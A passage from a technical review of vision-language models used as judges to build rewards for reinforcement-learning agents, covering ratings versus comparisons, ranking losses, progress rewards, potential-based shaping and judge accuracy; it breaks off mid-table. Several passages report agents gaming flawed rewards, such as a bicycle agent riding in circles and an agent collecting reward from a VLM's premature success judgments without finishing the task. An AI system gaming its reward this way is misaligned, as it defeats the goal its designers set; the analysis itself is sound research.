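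Another option is to retrain the judge, as Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues did by training PaliGemma on about 100 captions. The large improvement suggests that the model needed only a few examples of how to describe Meta-World scenes. *VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) goes further by training a vision-language model specifically to express preferences about robot manipulation. Retraining takes little effort when a stronger model can supply the captions, but it loses part of the original appeal, which was that a general model could judge a new task from a one-sentence description.

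### Ratings instead of comparisons

The sharpest disagreement in this part of the literature is over ratings. Wang and colleagues got better results from comparisons than from scores for single images, but Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*.

They object that a single comparison conveys little information, that a query about two attempts takes about twice as much processing as a query about one, and that when both attempts are equally bad, the VLM either reports a difference that doesn't exist or gives an answer that the program discards. They therefore show Gemini 1.5 Pro one attempt at a time and ask for a rating such as "bad", "average" or "good". Even a very bad attempt gets a usable rating, so no query is wasted.

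The reward model still produces a number for each state. To connect these numbers with the ratings, Luu and colleagues add up the scores in a clip and rescale the total to a value R between 0 and 1. They divide that range at boundaries b₀ = 0, b₁, b₂ and so on up to 1, and set the probability of rating i as proportional to

exp[−(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁)]

The product of the two brackets is negative only when R lies between the two boundaries, so the rating whose interval contains R gets the highest probability. The program places the boundaries so that the number of clips in each interval roughly matches the number the VLM gave that rating.

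The method is unstable in this basic form. Almost every clip is "bad" at the start of training, so a batch may contain no other rating, and the reward model learns to predict "bad" for everything. Luu and colleagues solve this by including examples of every rating in each batch and giving rare ratings more weight. They also use a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Each change helped, and the new loss helped most.

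The repaired ratings beat every alternative on six of seven sets of tasks. Three of the seven were Meta-World tasks, and the other four came from ALFRED, a simulated household where an agent follows instructions such as "Pick up the mug in the coffee maker". Comparisons did about as well as ratings on opening a drawer, but they did much worse on most of the others and almost completely failed in ALFRED.

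These findings conflict less than they seem to. Both groups found that plain ratings work badly. The fine-grained scores of Wang and colleagues probably failed on the drawer task because most images had received a 0, the same imbalance that Luu and colleagues describe. Luu and colleagues also found that a few coarse levels, balanced batches and a different loss can make ratings work.

Their experiment tests repaired ratings against unrepaired comparisons. For the pairwise method, they used Wang and colleagues' original code, although a loss that resists wrong labels could work for pairs too. They also report that this code performed worse on the soccer task than Wang and colleagues had found.

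The query budget also matters. Luu and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries for each Meta-World task, half the maximum in the original experiments, but only 1,500 for all 20 ALFRED tasks together. That is 75 comparisons per task, which is very few for learning to find a mug in a kitchen. In ALFRED, the same number of queries also produced more labels from ratings than from comparisons, because the rating prompt asked for a separate rating of every step in a sequence of pictures, while the comparison prompt asked for one answer about two whole sequences. The rating prompt also included a note that "average" could mean that the target object had come into view, a useful hint about intermediate progress that the comparison prompt lacked.

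A rough calculation shows that ratings aren't always more informative than comparisons. A choice among three equally common ratings carries 1.58 bits of information, against 1 bit for an evenly balanced comparison. But if an incompetent agent produces states that are 90% "bad", with the rest split evenly between the other two levels, a rating carries only 0.57 bits on average. Comparisons also become less informative, since 81% of random pairs would contain two bad states.

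The best number of levels depended on the task. Two worked best for sweeping a cube into a hole, where the cube is either in or not, and three worked best for opening a drawer. Four did worse on both, probably because the VLM used them less consistently. This fits the older argument for comparisons, that models apply a fine scale inconsistently across separate queries. The evidence so far favours comparisons over fine-grained scores, but it doesn't settle whether comparisons are better than two or three well-defined levels.

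Zheng and colleagues used two labels, "helpful" and "unhelpful", for NetHack messages and tried two ways of turning the labels into a reward. The simpler method stores each message and its label in a table, and gives the agent a reward of 1 when a message labelled helpful appears and 0 otherwise. A message not yet in the table also gives a reward of 0 and joins the queue for labelling. The other method trains a classifier on the labels and gives a reward of 1 when the predicted probability of "helpful" passes a threshold, so it can also reward messages that resemble labelled ones. Both methods give the same reward for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds.

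A reward model trained on pairwise rankings can tell these apart, but it did no better on the standard NetHack tasks, where knowing which events are good may be enough. NetHack's messages are short and repetitive, and Llama labeled about 810,000 of them in a run of two billion steps. A table of exact matches would be useless for camera images, which almost never repeat.

### Ranking several images at once

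If one comparison carries too little information, another solution is to show the VLM more images and ask for a full ranking. Katkuri and colleagues tried this with three, four and five images in the experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna described earlier. They trained the reward model with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the images, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If r₁ is the score of the top image and r_K the score of the last, then

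P(ranking) = ∏ₖ exp(rₖ) / [exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K)]

Suppose the reward model scores an image of a fully open drawer at 2.0, a half-open one at 1.2 and a closed one at 0.4. The probability that the open drawer ranks first is 7.39 / 12.20, or 0.61. The probability that the half-open drawer then ranks above the closed one is 3.32 / 4.81, or 0.69. The probability of the whole ranking is 0.61 × 0.69, or 0.42. With only two images, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

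Katkuri and colleagues also tried breaking each ranking into pairs. A ranking of five images contains ten pairwise comparisons, so one query gives the reward model ten labels. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs, all with four groups of images per round.

| What the VLM judged | How the reward model used it | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two images, one prompt | Pair | 89% | 39% | 38% |
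| Two images, two prompts | Pair | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Three images | Full ranking | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Three images | Broken into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Four images | Full ranking | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Four images | Broken into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Five images | Full ranking | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Five images | Broken into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |

There is no clear winner. The standard errors for the door and the button are often above 10 percentage points and reach 22, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Katkuri and colleagues tested whether full rankings did better or worse than the same rankings broken into pairs. Only the gap of 26% to 7% on the button was significant (p = 0.045), and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.405).

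Ten times as many comparisons did not produce a large gain, though they should have helped a lot if the only problem with pairs were that each one provides too little information. The additional comparisons may be less accurate, since the VLM has more images to keep apart. They are also not independent, because if the VLM misreads one image out of five, the mistake can affect four of the ten pairs. The table also casts some doubt on the two-prompt procedure, since asking GPT-5.6 Luna to describe the images before choosing doubled the number of queries without a consistent benefit.

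Rankings may still be worthwhile when queries are expensive. With a single ranking of three images per round, or 182 queries in all, agents opened the drawer 49% of the time on average. But the five runs had success rates of 0%, 15%, 65%, 80% and 85%, so the outcome of any one run with so few labels is hard to predict.

### Judging progress between two moments

All the methods so far end with a score for each state or clip. Chen and colleagues argue that for some tasks no such score can exist, even if every label is correct. Their example is RingWorld, where an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. Suppose the loop has four positions. A score that rises with every clockwise step would need

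r(1) < r(2) < r(3) < r(4) < r(1)

which is impossible, because r(1) can't be less than itself. More labels or better filtering won't help, since the fault lies in the form of the reward. In their experiment, an agent with a score for each state failed to learn the task, while one with a reward for progress between states succeeded.

Few practical tasks are perfect loops, but similar trouble can arise when the camera shows only part of the world. In Minecraft, a view of an empty meadow might come just before the agent finds a cow or just after it has lost one. Chen and colleagues also observed that the scores of individual states shifted a lot during training as the agent reached new states and the reward model adjusted to them, while judgments of progress between two moments were steadier.

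Their progress network therefore takes two pictures, the current one and the one from 16 steps earlier, and estimates the probability that the first is better. The program runs it in both orders. Let p⁺ be the probability that the current picture is better when it comes first, and p⁻ the probability that the earlier picture is better when that one comes first. The reward for progress is then

- +1 if p⁺ is above 0.52 and p⁻ is below 0.48
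- −1 if p⁻ is above 0.52 and p⁺ is below 0.48
- 0 otherwise.

If p⁺ is 0.60 and p⁻ is 0.45, the network favours the current picture in both orders and the agent gets a reward of 1. If p⁺ is 0.60 and p⁻ is 0.55, the network favours whichever picture comes first, so the agent gets no reward. The threshold is barely above 0.5, so the check mainly tests for consistency and requires little confidence. Agents did notably worse without the check. It takes less computation than the double check of Tu and colleagues, because it swaps the inputs of a small network and needs no extra VLM queries. Like any swap test, it can't catch a misreading that occurs in both orders.

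The agent's final reward is an equal mix of this progress reward and an ordinary score for the current state. On six simpler tasks from other simulators, including the drawer and the rope, both this mix and Wang and colleagues' method reached 100%. The two methods differed in Minecraft. The table gives success rates with standard errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied the labels for both methods, and the last column shows agents trained on a human-written dense reward.

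| Minecraft task | Method of Wang and colleagues | Score plus progress | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 53% ± 36 | 85% ± 5 | 99% ± 4 |
| Milk a cow | 50% ± 32 | 95% ± 0 | 38% ± 15 |
| Shear a sheep | 47% ± 38 | 70% ± 10 | 67% ± 25 |
| Hunt a cow | 29% ± 22 | 52% ± 2 | 58% ± 33 |

Since the same VLM labelled the pairs for both methods, the improvement probably comes from how the reward used the labels, not from better judgments. The large standard errors in the first column suggest that some runs learned the task and others didn't, so the progress reward seems to have made learning more dependable. However, the evidence is limited because each figure comes from three runs with five test episodes each, and Chen and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later collapse.

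The main advantage of a progress reward is that it can represent a loop, but this means it can also reward an agent for going round one. If the network wrongly classifies each part of a circular walk as progress, the agent could collect a reward on every lap. Rewarding the change in a single score prevents this, because the gains and losses around any closed path add up to zero. Chen and colleagues tried rewarding the difference between the two pictures' scores, but this performed worse than the progress network. They attribute the result to errors in the individual scores, which make the difference unreliable.

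## The view that the labels should only guide exploration

In the methods described so far, the labels help define the agent's goal, so a labeling mistake that survives training becomes part of that goal. Müller and Kudenko instead keep a sparse reward that is known to be true, such as 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise, and use the labels only to help the agent find that reward sooner. Errors in the labels can then slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

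*Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes a robot-learning method that uses the same kind of extra reward. It says that VLM scores are useful for coarse judgments but don't change smoothly from one moment to the next, and that small inconsistencies in the scores can misdirect an agent's exploration.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Reward shaping, an old technique that adds rewards for progress, can go wrong even without a language model. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle, rewarding it for riding towards a goal but not penalising it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

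Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that prevents this. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough guess at how good the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the true reward. Moving to a state with a much higher potential earns something, and moving back costs it again.

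To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, … and ends in s_T, discounting each step as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every term in the middle, such as γΦ(s₁), appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel (a telescoping sum). If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The proof doesn't require Φ to be sensible. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, an extra reward of any other form may change the best policy.

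Suppose a drawer takes three steps to open, γ is 0.9, and the agent gets a true reward of 1 on the third step, when the episode ends. A sensible potential might be 0.2 for the closed drawer, 0.5 for partly open and 0.8 for nearly open. A backwards potential, learned from labels that consistently favour the more closed drawer, might be 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. In both cases the potential is 0 once the episode is over. With the sensible potential, the extra rewards for opening the drawer are

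- 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25
- 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22
- 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.80

and their discounted total is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.22 − 0.81 × 0.80 = −0.20. The true reward arrives on the third step and is worth 0.81 after discounting. The table compares this attempt with one in which the agent does nothing for three steps.

| Potential | What the agent does | Extra reward at each step | Discounted extra reward | Return including true reward |
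|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Opens the drawer | 0.25, 0.22, −0.80 | −0.20 | 0.61 |
| Sensible | Leaves it closed | −0.02, −0.02, −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Backwards | Opens the drawer | −0.34, −0.31, −0.10 | −0.70 | 0.11 |
| Backwards | Leaves it closed | −0.07, −0.07, −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

Opening the drawer is better by 0.81 with either potential, the same as without shaping. But the first step towards opening it gives a reward of 0.25 with the sensible potential and -0.34 with the backwards one, while doing nothing brings only a very small penalty. With the backwards potential, an agent that has never seen the drawer open would therefore learn at first to leave it alone.

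The γ in the formula matters too. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which applies this kind of shaping to robots, shows that if the extra reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel, and the agent gains a little for every moment it spends in a state with a high potential. It may then prefer to stay near the goal instead of finishing the task.

### Making a potential from cheap labels

Müller and Kudenko call their method VLM-PBRS, where PBRS stands for potential-based reward shaping. It follows the cycle of Wang and colleagues up to the point where the reward model has a score r(s) for each state. VLM-PBRS then turns that score into a potential:

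Φ(s) = 0.9 / [1 + exp(−r(s))], or 0 if the episode has ended

The fraction maps any score into the range from 0 to 0.9. The upper limit comes from their earlier paper, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025). With this limit, the extra reward can never fall below −0.9, so a step that reaches the goal and earns a true reward of 1 always has a positive total. If the potential could reach 1.5, the final step from a nearly open drawer to an open one might total −0.5, and the agent would at first learn to avoid it. The best policy would be the same, but the agent would take longer to find it.

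Because errors should only slow training, Müller and Kudenko could use small models. They chose the 16-billion-parameter Ovis2 for Meta-World and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL for Franka Kitchen, the smallest versions that reliably answered in the required format. Both run on a single graphics card. The researchers use a single prompt to ask the model what the two images have in common, how they differ with respect to the goal, and which is better.

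### Results with the same labels used in two ways

Müller and Kudenko tested VLM-PBRS on four Meta-World tasks and three Franka Kitchen tasks, with five runs of each. Training lasted a million steps, with 20 pairs compared every 4,000 steps, or about 5,000 comparisons. The true reward was 1 for every step on which the object was in its goal position. Every episode lasted 500 steps in Meta-World and 280 in Franka Kitchen, even if the agent reached the goal early. They measured the discounted total of this true reward instead of the success rate, so a policy that reached the goal slowly or failed to stay there scored lower.

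The experiments compared VLM-PBRS with the sparse reward alone and with a hand-written dense reward that used distances available only from the simulator. They also compared it with a version that added the learned score from RL-VLM-F, Wang and colleagues' method, directly to the sparse reward. This version used the same small models and prompts as VLM-PBRS, so the main difference was how the labels entered the reward.

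| Task | VLM-PBRS | RL-VLM-F added to the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | Learned faster than with the hand-written reward | Interfered with learning a good policy |
| Opening a window | Better than the sparse reward | Similar to VLM-PBRS |
| Opening a microwave | Better than the sparse reward | Similar to VLM-PBRS |
| Turning on a burner | Better than the sparse reward | Interfered with learning a good policy |
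| Flipping a light switch | Better than the sparse reward | Interfered with learning a good policy |
| Opening a drawer | Slightly better than the sparse reward | Fell below the sparse reward |
| Opening a door | Slightly better than the sparse reward | Fell below the sparse reward |

On the button and window tasks, every VLM-PBRS run was close to the best policy within about 200,000 steps. Learning was slower and less reliable on the kitchen task, where the robot has more joints to control.

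The drawer and door tasks are the hardest test of the argument, because Ovis2's labels there were no better than chance. Excluding "no preference" answers, their accuracy was 47.7% and 48.5%, while always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. VLM-PBRS still did no worse than the sparse reward, as supporters of the argument would hope, but its small advantage is harder to explain. Müller and Kudenko suggest that a few good labels may have helped, or that the extra rewards simply encouraged exploration. The second explanation is plausible, since agents on the door task also beat the sparse reward when the researchers reversed every label.

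Label accuracy alone doesn't explain where RL-VLM-F failed. It did worse than VLM-PBRS on the burner, where about 70% of the labels were right, but just as well on the window, where only 55% were. One possible reason is that Müller and Kudenko measured accuracy on images from expert attempts. An agent that maximises the learned score will seek out any state the reward model scores too highly, and such states may never appear in an expert's attempt.

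This comparison is slightly unfair to RL-VLM-F. The learned score ranged from 0 to 1 and counted in full at every step, so an overrated state could receive nearly as much reward as success. A smaller weight on the score might have limited the damage. Wang and colleagues had also succeeded on the drawer task using labels from Gemini-Pro, a much larger model. The results are good evidence that shaping works even with poor labels, but they don't show that better labels would fail when used as a reward.

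### No guarantee about speed

The proof concerns which policy is best, and an agent may take a very long time to find it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studies simple agents that keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. The paper shows that shaping with a fixed potential affects such an agent's behaviour in the same way as adding Φ(s) to its initial Q-values and training on the true reward alone. The labels therefore act as a first guess, which experience gradually corrects. But if the initial Q-values are too low, the time needed to reach a goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

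A good ranking of states doesn't guarantee fast learning either. In their 2025 experiments, Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a small grid a perfect potential, based on its true distance from the goal. They added various constants to the potential of every state except the final ones, which doesn't change the ranking of states or the best policy. Yet with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the agent learned the task within 250,000 steps when the constant suited its initial Q-values and made no progress with the other constants.

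The discount factor causes a further difficulty. A small improvement δ in the potential earns a positive extra reward only if

δ > Φ(s) × (1 − γ) / γ

With VLM-PBRS's γ of 0.99, an agent at a potential of 0.8 must raise it by about 0.008 per step to avoid losing reward. An expert who opens the drawer in 50 steps and raises the potential evenly from 0 to 0.9 gains 0.018 per step, which is more than enough. A beginner moving at a third of that speed gains 0.006 per step and would start to lose reward despite making progress once the potential passed about 0.6.

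VLM-PBRS also keeps changing its potential as new labels arrive. Müller and Kudenko cite a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko, which extends the guarantee to potentials that change over time. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this theorem assumes each reward uses the potentials that were current when the agent acted. VLM-PBRS instead recalculates all the extra rewards in the agent's memory with its latest potential. By Bahrpeyma's analysis, the guarantee still holds at any given moment, because both halves of each extra reward use the same potential and the original 1999 theorem applies. But the agent is solving a series of slightly different problems, and neither theorem covers how well a neural network will learn under those conditions. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that the frequent changes may hinder learning.

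### The potential at the end of an episode

The cancellation also fails if the final state keeps its potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the starting state has a potential of 0 and there is no discounting, the totals are 1,000 and 110, so the agent chooses the ending with no true reward. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the true rewards of 0 and 100. The final potential must also be set to zero when an episode ends because it runs out of time.

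*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a drawback of setting the final potential to zero. All attempts that miss the goal then have the same return. In the drawer example, an agent that opens the drawer partway and then runs out of time gets a total of −0.20, the same as one that never moves. The potential can still help an algorithm that learns from individual steps, but the totals alone don't show which failure came closer. The paper's method therefore keeps final potentials, which loses the guarantee but is meant to speed up learning.

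*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar choice for language-model agents in the simulated worlds ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. A separate model, Qwen3-VL-32B, judges how far an agent has got through a list of milestones, and the milestone reached sets the potential. The researchers calculate the extra reward at each step with the usual γ but discount later rewards more heavily when adding them up, so the terms no longer cancel. Two attempts with the same outcome can then receive different credit if one stalled on the way.

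Success rates were 3 to 8 percentage points higher than with training on final outcomes alone in all six comparisons, each averaged over three runs. Since that was the only alternative tested, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain depended on abandoning the guarantee. Unlike VLM-PBRS, the method also needs one successful example of each task to write the milestones.

### Where the true reward comes from

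A more serious limitation is that shaping protects the true reward only if there is one. In a simulator, a short program can check whether the drawer is open. A robot in a real kitchen needs a sensor, a person or another model to make that check. If a VLM makes it, the VLM's errors become part of the goal again, and shaping does not remove them.

Recent attempts to use VLMs this way show how it can fail. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a VLM's judgments served as the reward for a simulated assembly task. The VLM often reported success too early, and the agent collected more and more reward without completing the task. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave the highest score to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it. *VLAW* (2026) found that a small Qwen3-VL model answered "yes" too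 often when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Accepting only answers with a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false successes.

*Robo-Dopamine* uses the same shaping formula as VLM-PBRS, with a potential from a VLM trained on about 3,400 hours of video. To let robots learn without constant supervision, it also counts a task as complete when that VLM's estimate of progress reaches 95%. In simulation, *Robo-Dopamine* reports similar final success rates with shaping (81.0%) and with a sparse reward (79.9%), but shaping reduced the number of attempts needed to get most of the way to those rates from 560 to 395. The theory would predict this result if shaping affects only the speed of learning. On eight real tasks, the gap in success rates was much larger, with 95.2% for shaping and 68.0% for the sparse reward, perhaps because training on a real robot has to stop before the sparse-reward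 method catches up.

Those results are strong, but the guarantee here covers only the goal of raising the VLM's estimate to 95%. In a separate test on 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, the trained VLM misjudged whether the task was complete in 13 cases, and GPT-5 did so in 29. The general-purpose models often mistook near misses for successes.

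## How often the judgments are right

Shaping limits the damage from wrong labels, but whether that protection is needed depends on how many labels are wrong. Published accuracies for pairwise judgments range from about a third to more than 90%. The difficulty of the pairs seems to explain at least as much of this spread as the quality of the model does.

### Close and distant pairs

To check Gemini-Pro's and GPT-4V's labels, Wang and colleagues measured how much the two states in each pair differed in true progress on the task, such as how far the drawer had moved. They sorted the pairs into ten bins by the size of this difference and plotted the shares of correct answers, errors and abstentions in each. On all seven tasks, correct answers generally became more common as the difference grew, while errors and abstentions became rarer. The trend was clearest for balancing the pole, opening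 the drawer and pushing the ball.

A single accuracy figure depends heavily on the mix of close and distant pairs in the test. Suppose a model is right on 60% of close pairs and 95% of distant ones. Its accuracy is 67% on a test with four close pairs for every distant one, and 88% with the proportions reversed.

Randomly sampled pairs of states are mostly close in progress. If progress runs from 0 to 1 and every level is equally common among the saved states, the probability that two random states differ by less than d is 2d − d². So 19% of pairs differ by less than 0.1, 75% by less than 0.5, and only 1% by more than 0.9. Early in training, when most states show almost no progress, even more pairs are close. Accuracy measured on an expert's attempts, which pass through every stage of the task, may therefore overstate accuracy on a beginner's pairs.

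Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy varies with the time between frames in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*. They used eight tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, in which a robot moves objects between places such as a counter and a sink. Earlier methods for judging a robot's progress averaged 73% accuracy on frames more than seven seconds apart and 56% on frames one to five seconds apart. After training on pairs from the robot's own successes and failures, a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was only about 2 points less accurate on the closer frames than on the more distant ones. The images must therefore have contained most of the information needed to rank them.

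Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *PRM-as-a-Judge* using RoboPulse, a set of 1,800 pairs with small, medium and large gaps. Judges trained on robot recordings did better than general-purpose models, especially on the smallest changes.

### Models from 2024 and 2025

The widest comparison of general-purpose models on game and simulator images comes from Chen and colleagues. They used six of Wang and colleagues' tasks, leaving out cloth folding, and added the four Minecraft tasks. Each task had 100 pairs; the second image was better in 50 and worse or no different in the other 50. The averages below give each task equal weight.

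| Model | Lowest accuracy on a task | Highest accuracy on a task | Average over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70% (carrying water) | 91% (balancing a pole) | 82% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60% (pushing a ball) | 81% (rope, sweeping) | 68% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 52% (pushing a ball) | 90% (milking, shearing) | 67% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 53% (balancing a pole) | 79% (sweeping) | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50% (balancing a pole) | 76% (rope) | 63% |
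| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 50% (five tasks) | 85% (fighting a spider) | 59% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32% (balancing a pole) | 69% (hunting a cow) | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50% (seven tasks) | 54% (shearing) | 51% |
| CLIP | 7% (opening a drawer) | 67% (balancing a pole) | 51% |

With 100 pairs, chance has a noticeable effect on each figure. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs is

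√[p(1 − p) / n]

which is 0.04 when p is 0.80 and n is 100. The 95% range is about twice that, or ±8 points. At 50% it is ±10 points, so on any one task a model needs about 60% to be clearly better than guessing. Gemini 2.0 Flash probably did find the pole easier than the water, but the differences between its other eight tasks could be chance. The averages are more reliable, at about ±2 to 3 points, and Gemini's lead over GPT-4.1-nano is well outside that range.

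Gemma 3 scored exactly 50% on seven tasks, and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny did so on five. Random guessing would get exactly 50 out of 100 right only 8% of the time, so these models almost certainly gave the same answer, possibly "unsure", to nearly every pair.

CLIP judged only 7% of the drawer pairs correctly, far below chance. Reversing all its answers would give 93%, so CLIP detects something related to the drawer's position but consistently prefers the wrong state. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to keep the drawer shut. CLIP's average of 51% doesn't show this problem, because random and consistent errors can produce the same average.

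Gemini's figures are also slightly inflated. Chen and colleagues tried several prompts, and the table's results for carrying water and pushing a ball come from a longer prompt than the rest. With the short prompt they later used to train agents, accuracy was 58% for carrying water and 73% for pushing the ball, which lowers the average to 79%. Picking the best prompt for each task after seeing the results tends to overstate accuracy, because the best score is partly luck.

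A much larger sample comes from *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), by the group that developed the repaired ratings. Gemini 1.5 made 10,000 comparisons on each of four Meta-World tasks. Its accuracy was 70% for opening a drawer, 69% for sweeping, 81% for sliding a plate and 70% for opening a safe door. The sampling error is below 1 point, so chance can't explain error rates this high. But the comparisons were between short clips rather than single images, and two clips from the middle of similar attempts may differ very little.

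### Agreement with human experts

Some goals can't be checked against a simulator variable. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), agents in Gran Turismo 7 had to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". GPT-4.1 picked the best agent in each group of five by comparing them in pairs. It received video of each agent's race and a log of the car's states and actions.

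To test these choices, Ma and colleagues took ten groups, which gave 100 possible pairs. Ten people who knew the game each judged 20 to 30 pairs from video alone, and at least two people judged each pair.

| Judge | Agreement with the human experts |
|---|---|
| Another human expert | 78.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with log and video | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with log only | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with video only | 63.0% |

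With so few pairs, the 4-point gap between GPT-4.1 and the humans could easily be chance. The 11-point drop without the log is more convincing and more relevant here. Most methods in this field give the model pictures but no log, so 63% is a better guide to their accuracy than 74%.

Ma and colleagues regard the agreement between humans as an upper limit for the model, but a perfect judge would exceed it. Suppose every pair has a right answer, each expert finds it with probability h, the model finds it with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

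agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

If two experts are each right with probability h and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability h² + (1 − h)², which is 78.5% when h is about 88%. A perfect judge would agree with an individual expert 88% of the time. On the same assumptions, GPT-4.1's accuracy would be 82% with the log and video, and 67% with the video alone. These estimates are too high if people and models tend to make the same mistakes.

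### Tests of newer models

The tests from 2026 used newer models but were also harder. Sudhakar and colleagues gave Gemini 3 about 5,000 pairs of frames for each of the eight tasks in the simulated kitchen. In some pairs, both frames came from the same successful attempt, at most 16 steps apart. In others, one frame came from a successful attempt and the other from the same moment in a failed one. Gemini 3 judged 54.7% of these pairs correctly, and 55.4% of similar pairs from real robots.

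The average again hides consistent errors. Gemini 3 scored 71% on moving an object from the counter to a cabinet but 40% on moving one from the counter to the stove, which is too far below 50% to be due to chance. After its special training, the much smaller Qwen model averaged 94% in the simulated kitchen and 90% on the real robots.

*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboPulse++, a larger benchmark built from 700 recordings of real and simulated robots. Each model sees two frames taken a second apart and judges whether the robot has made progress or gone backwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 63% of the time, Qwen 3.6 Plus 59%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 35% and GPT-5.4 33%.

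GPT-5.4, one of the two lowest-scoring models, had an accuracy of 33%, yet its judgments of progress were right 94% of the time and its judgments of a setback 47% of the time. These figures are compatible only if most of its replies gave no usable direction and were counted as errors. The two lowest scores don't mean that these models usually gave the wrong direction.

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised only 29% of the setbacks, against 71% of the cases of progress. The published figures imply that about 81% of the pairs showed progress, so a program that always answered "progress" would have been right more often than any of the four models and almost as often as the best specialised judge, Robo-Dopamine, which scored 84%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure on such an uneven set. The share of setbacks recognised is a better one, and Robo-Dopamine recognised half.

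The next table sets these results beside the older ones.

| Model | Measured by | Material | Pairs | Source of the right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | Luu and colleagues | Clips from four Meta-World tasks | 10,000 per task | Ground-truth labels for the recordings | 69–81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | Chen and colleagues | Images from ten tasks | 100 per task | "Pseudo" ground truth | 70–91% |
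| GPT-4.1-nano (2025) | Chen and colleagues | Images from ten tasks | 100 per task | "Pseudo" ground truth | 60–81% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | Ma and colleagues | Logs and video of races | 100 | Human experts | 74% |
| Gemini 3 (2025) | Sudhakar and colleagues | Frames from eight kitchen tasks | About 5,000 per task | Order in time and final outcome | 55% |
| Four models from early 2026 | Liu, Shen and colleagues | Frames a second apart, 275 robot tasks | Several thousand | Human annotators | 33–63% |

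The later tests in the table use closer pairs and more varied scenes, so their lower scores are very unlikely to mean that models have become worse. Because none of these tests includes the older models on the same pairs, they can't show whether newer models judge better, or by how much.

There appears to be no published figure for how often the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026 pick the better of two game or simulator states. The experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna described earlier report how well the agents did, but not how many labels were right. The figures in the table come from models that have since been replaced, so they don't measure current accuracy, but they still help show which pairs are hard.

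### Prompts and frames

Accuracy may also depend on how researchers prompt the model. Wang and colleagues compared their two-prompt procedure with a single prompt that combined the same questions with the request for a label. With the single prompt, agents did worse on three of the four tasks tested. The comparison measured the agents' performance, so it doesn't directly show that the labels were less accurate.

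Chen and colleagues measured how often the labels were right. One prompt asked the model to choose immediately. Another let it answer freely and then turn its answer into a label. A third, following Wang and colleagues, asked it to describe both images and the difference between them before choosing. The figures are averages over the ten tasks.

| Model | Choose immediately | Answer freely, then choose | Describe both images, then choose |
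|---|---|---|---|
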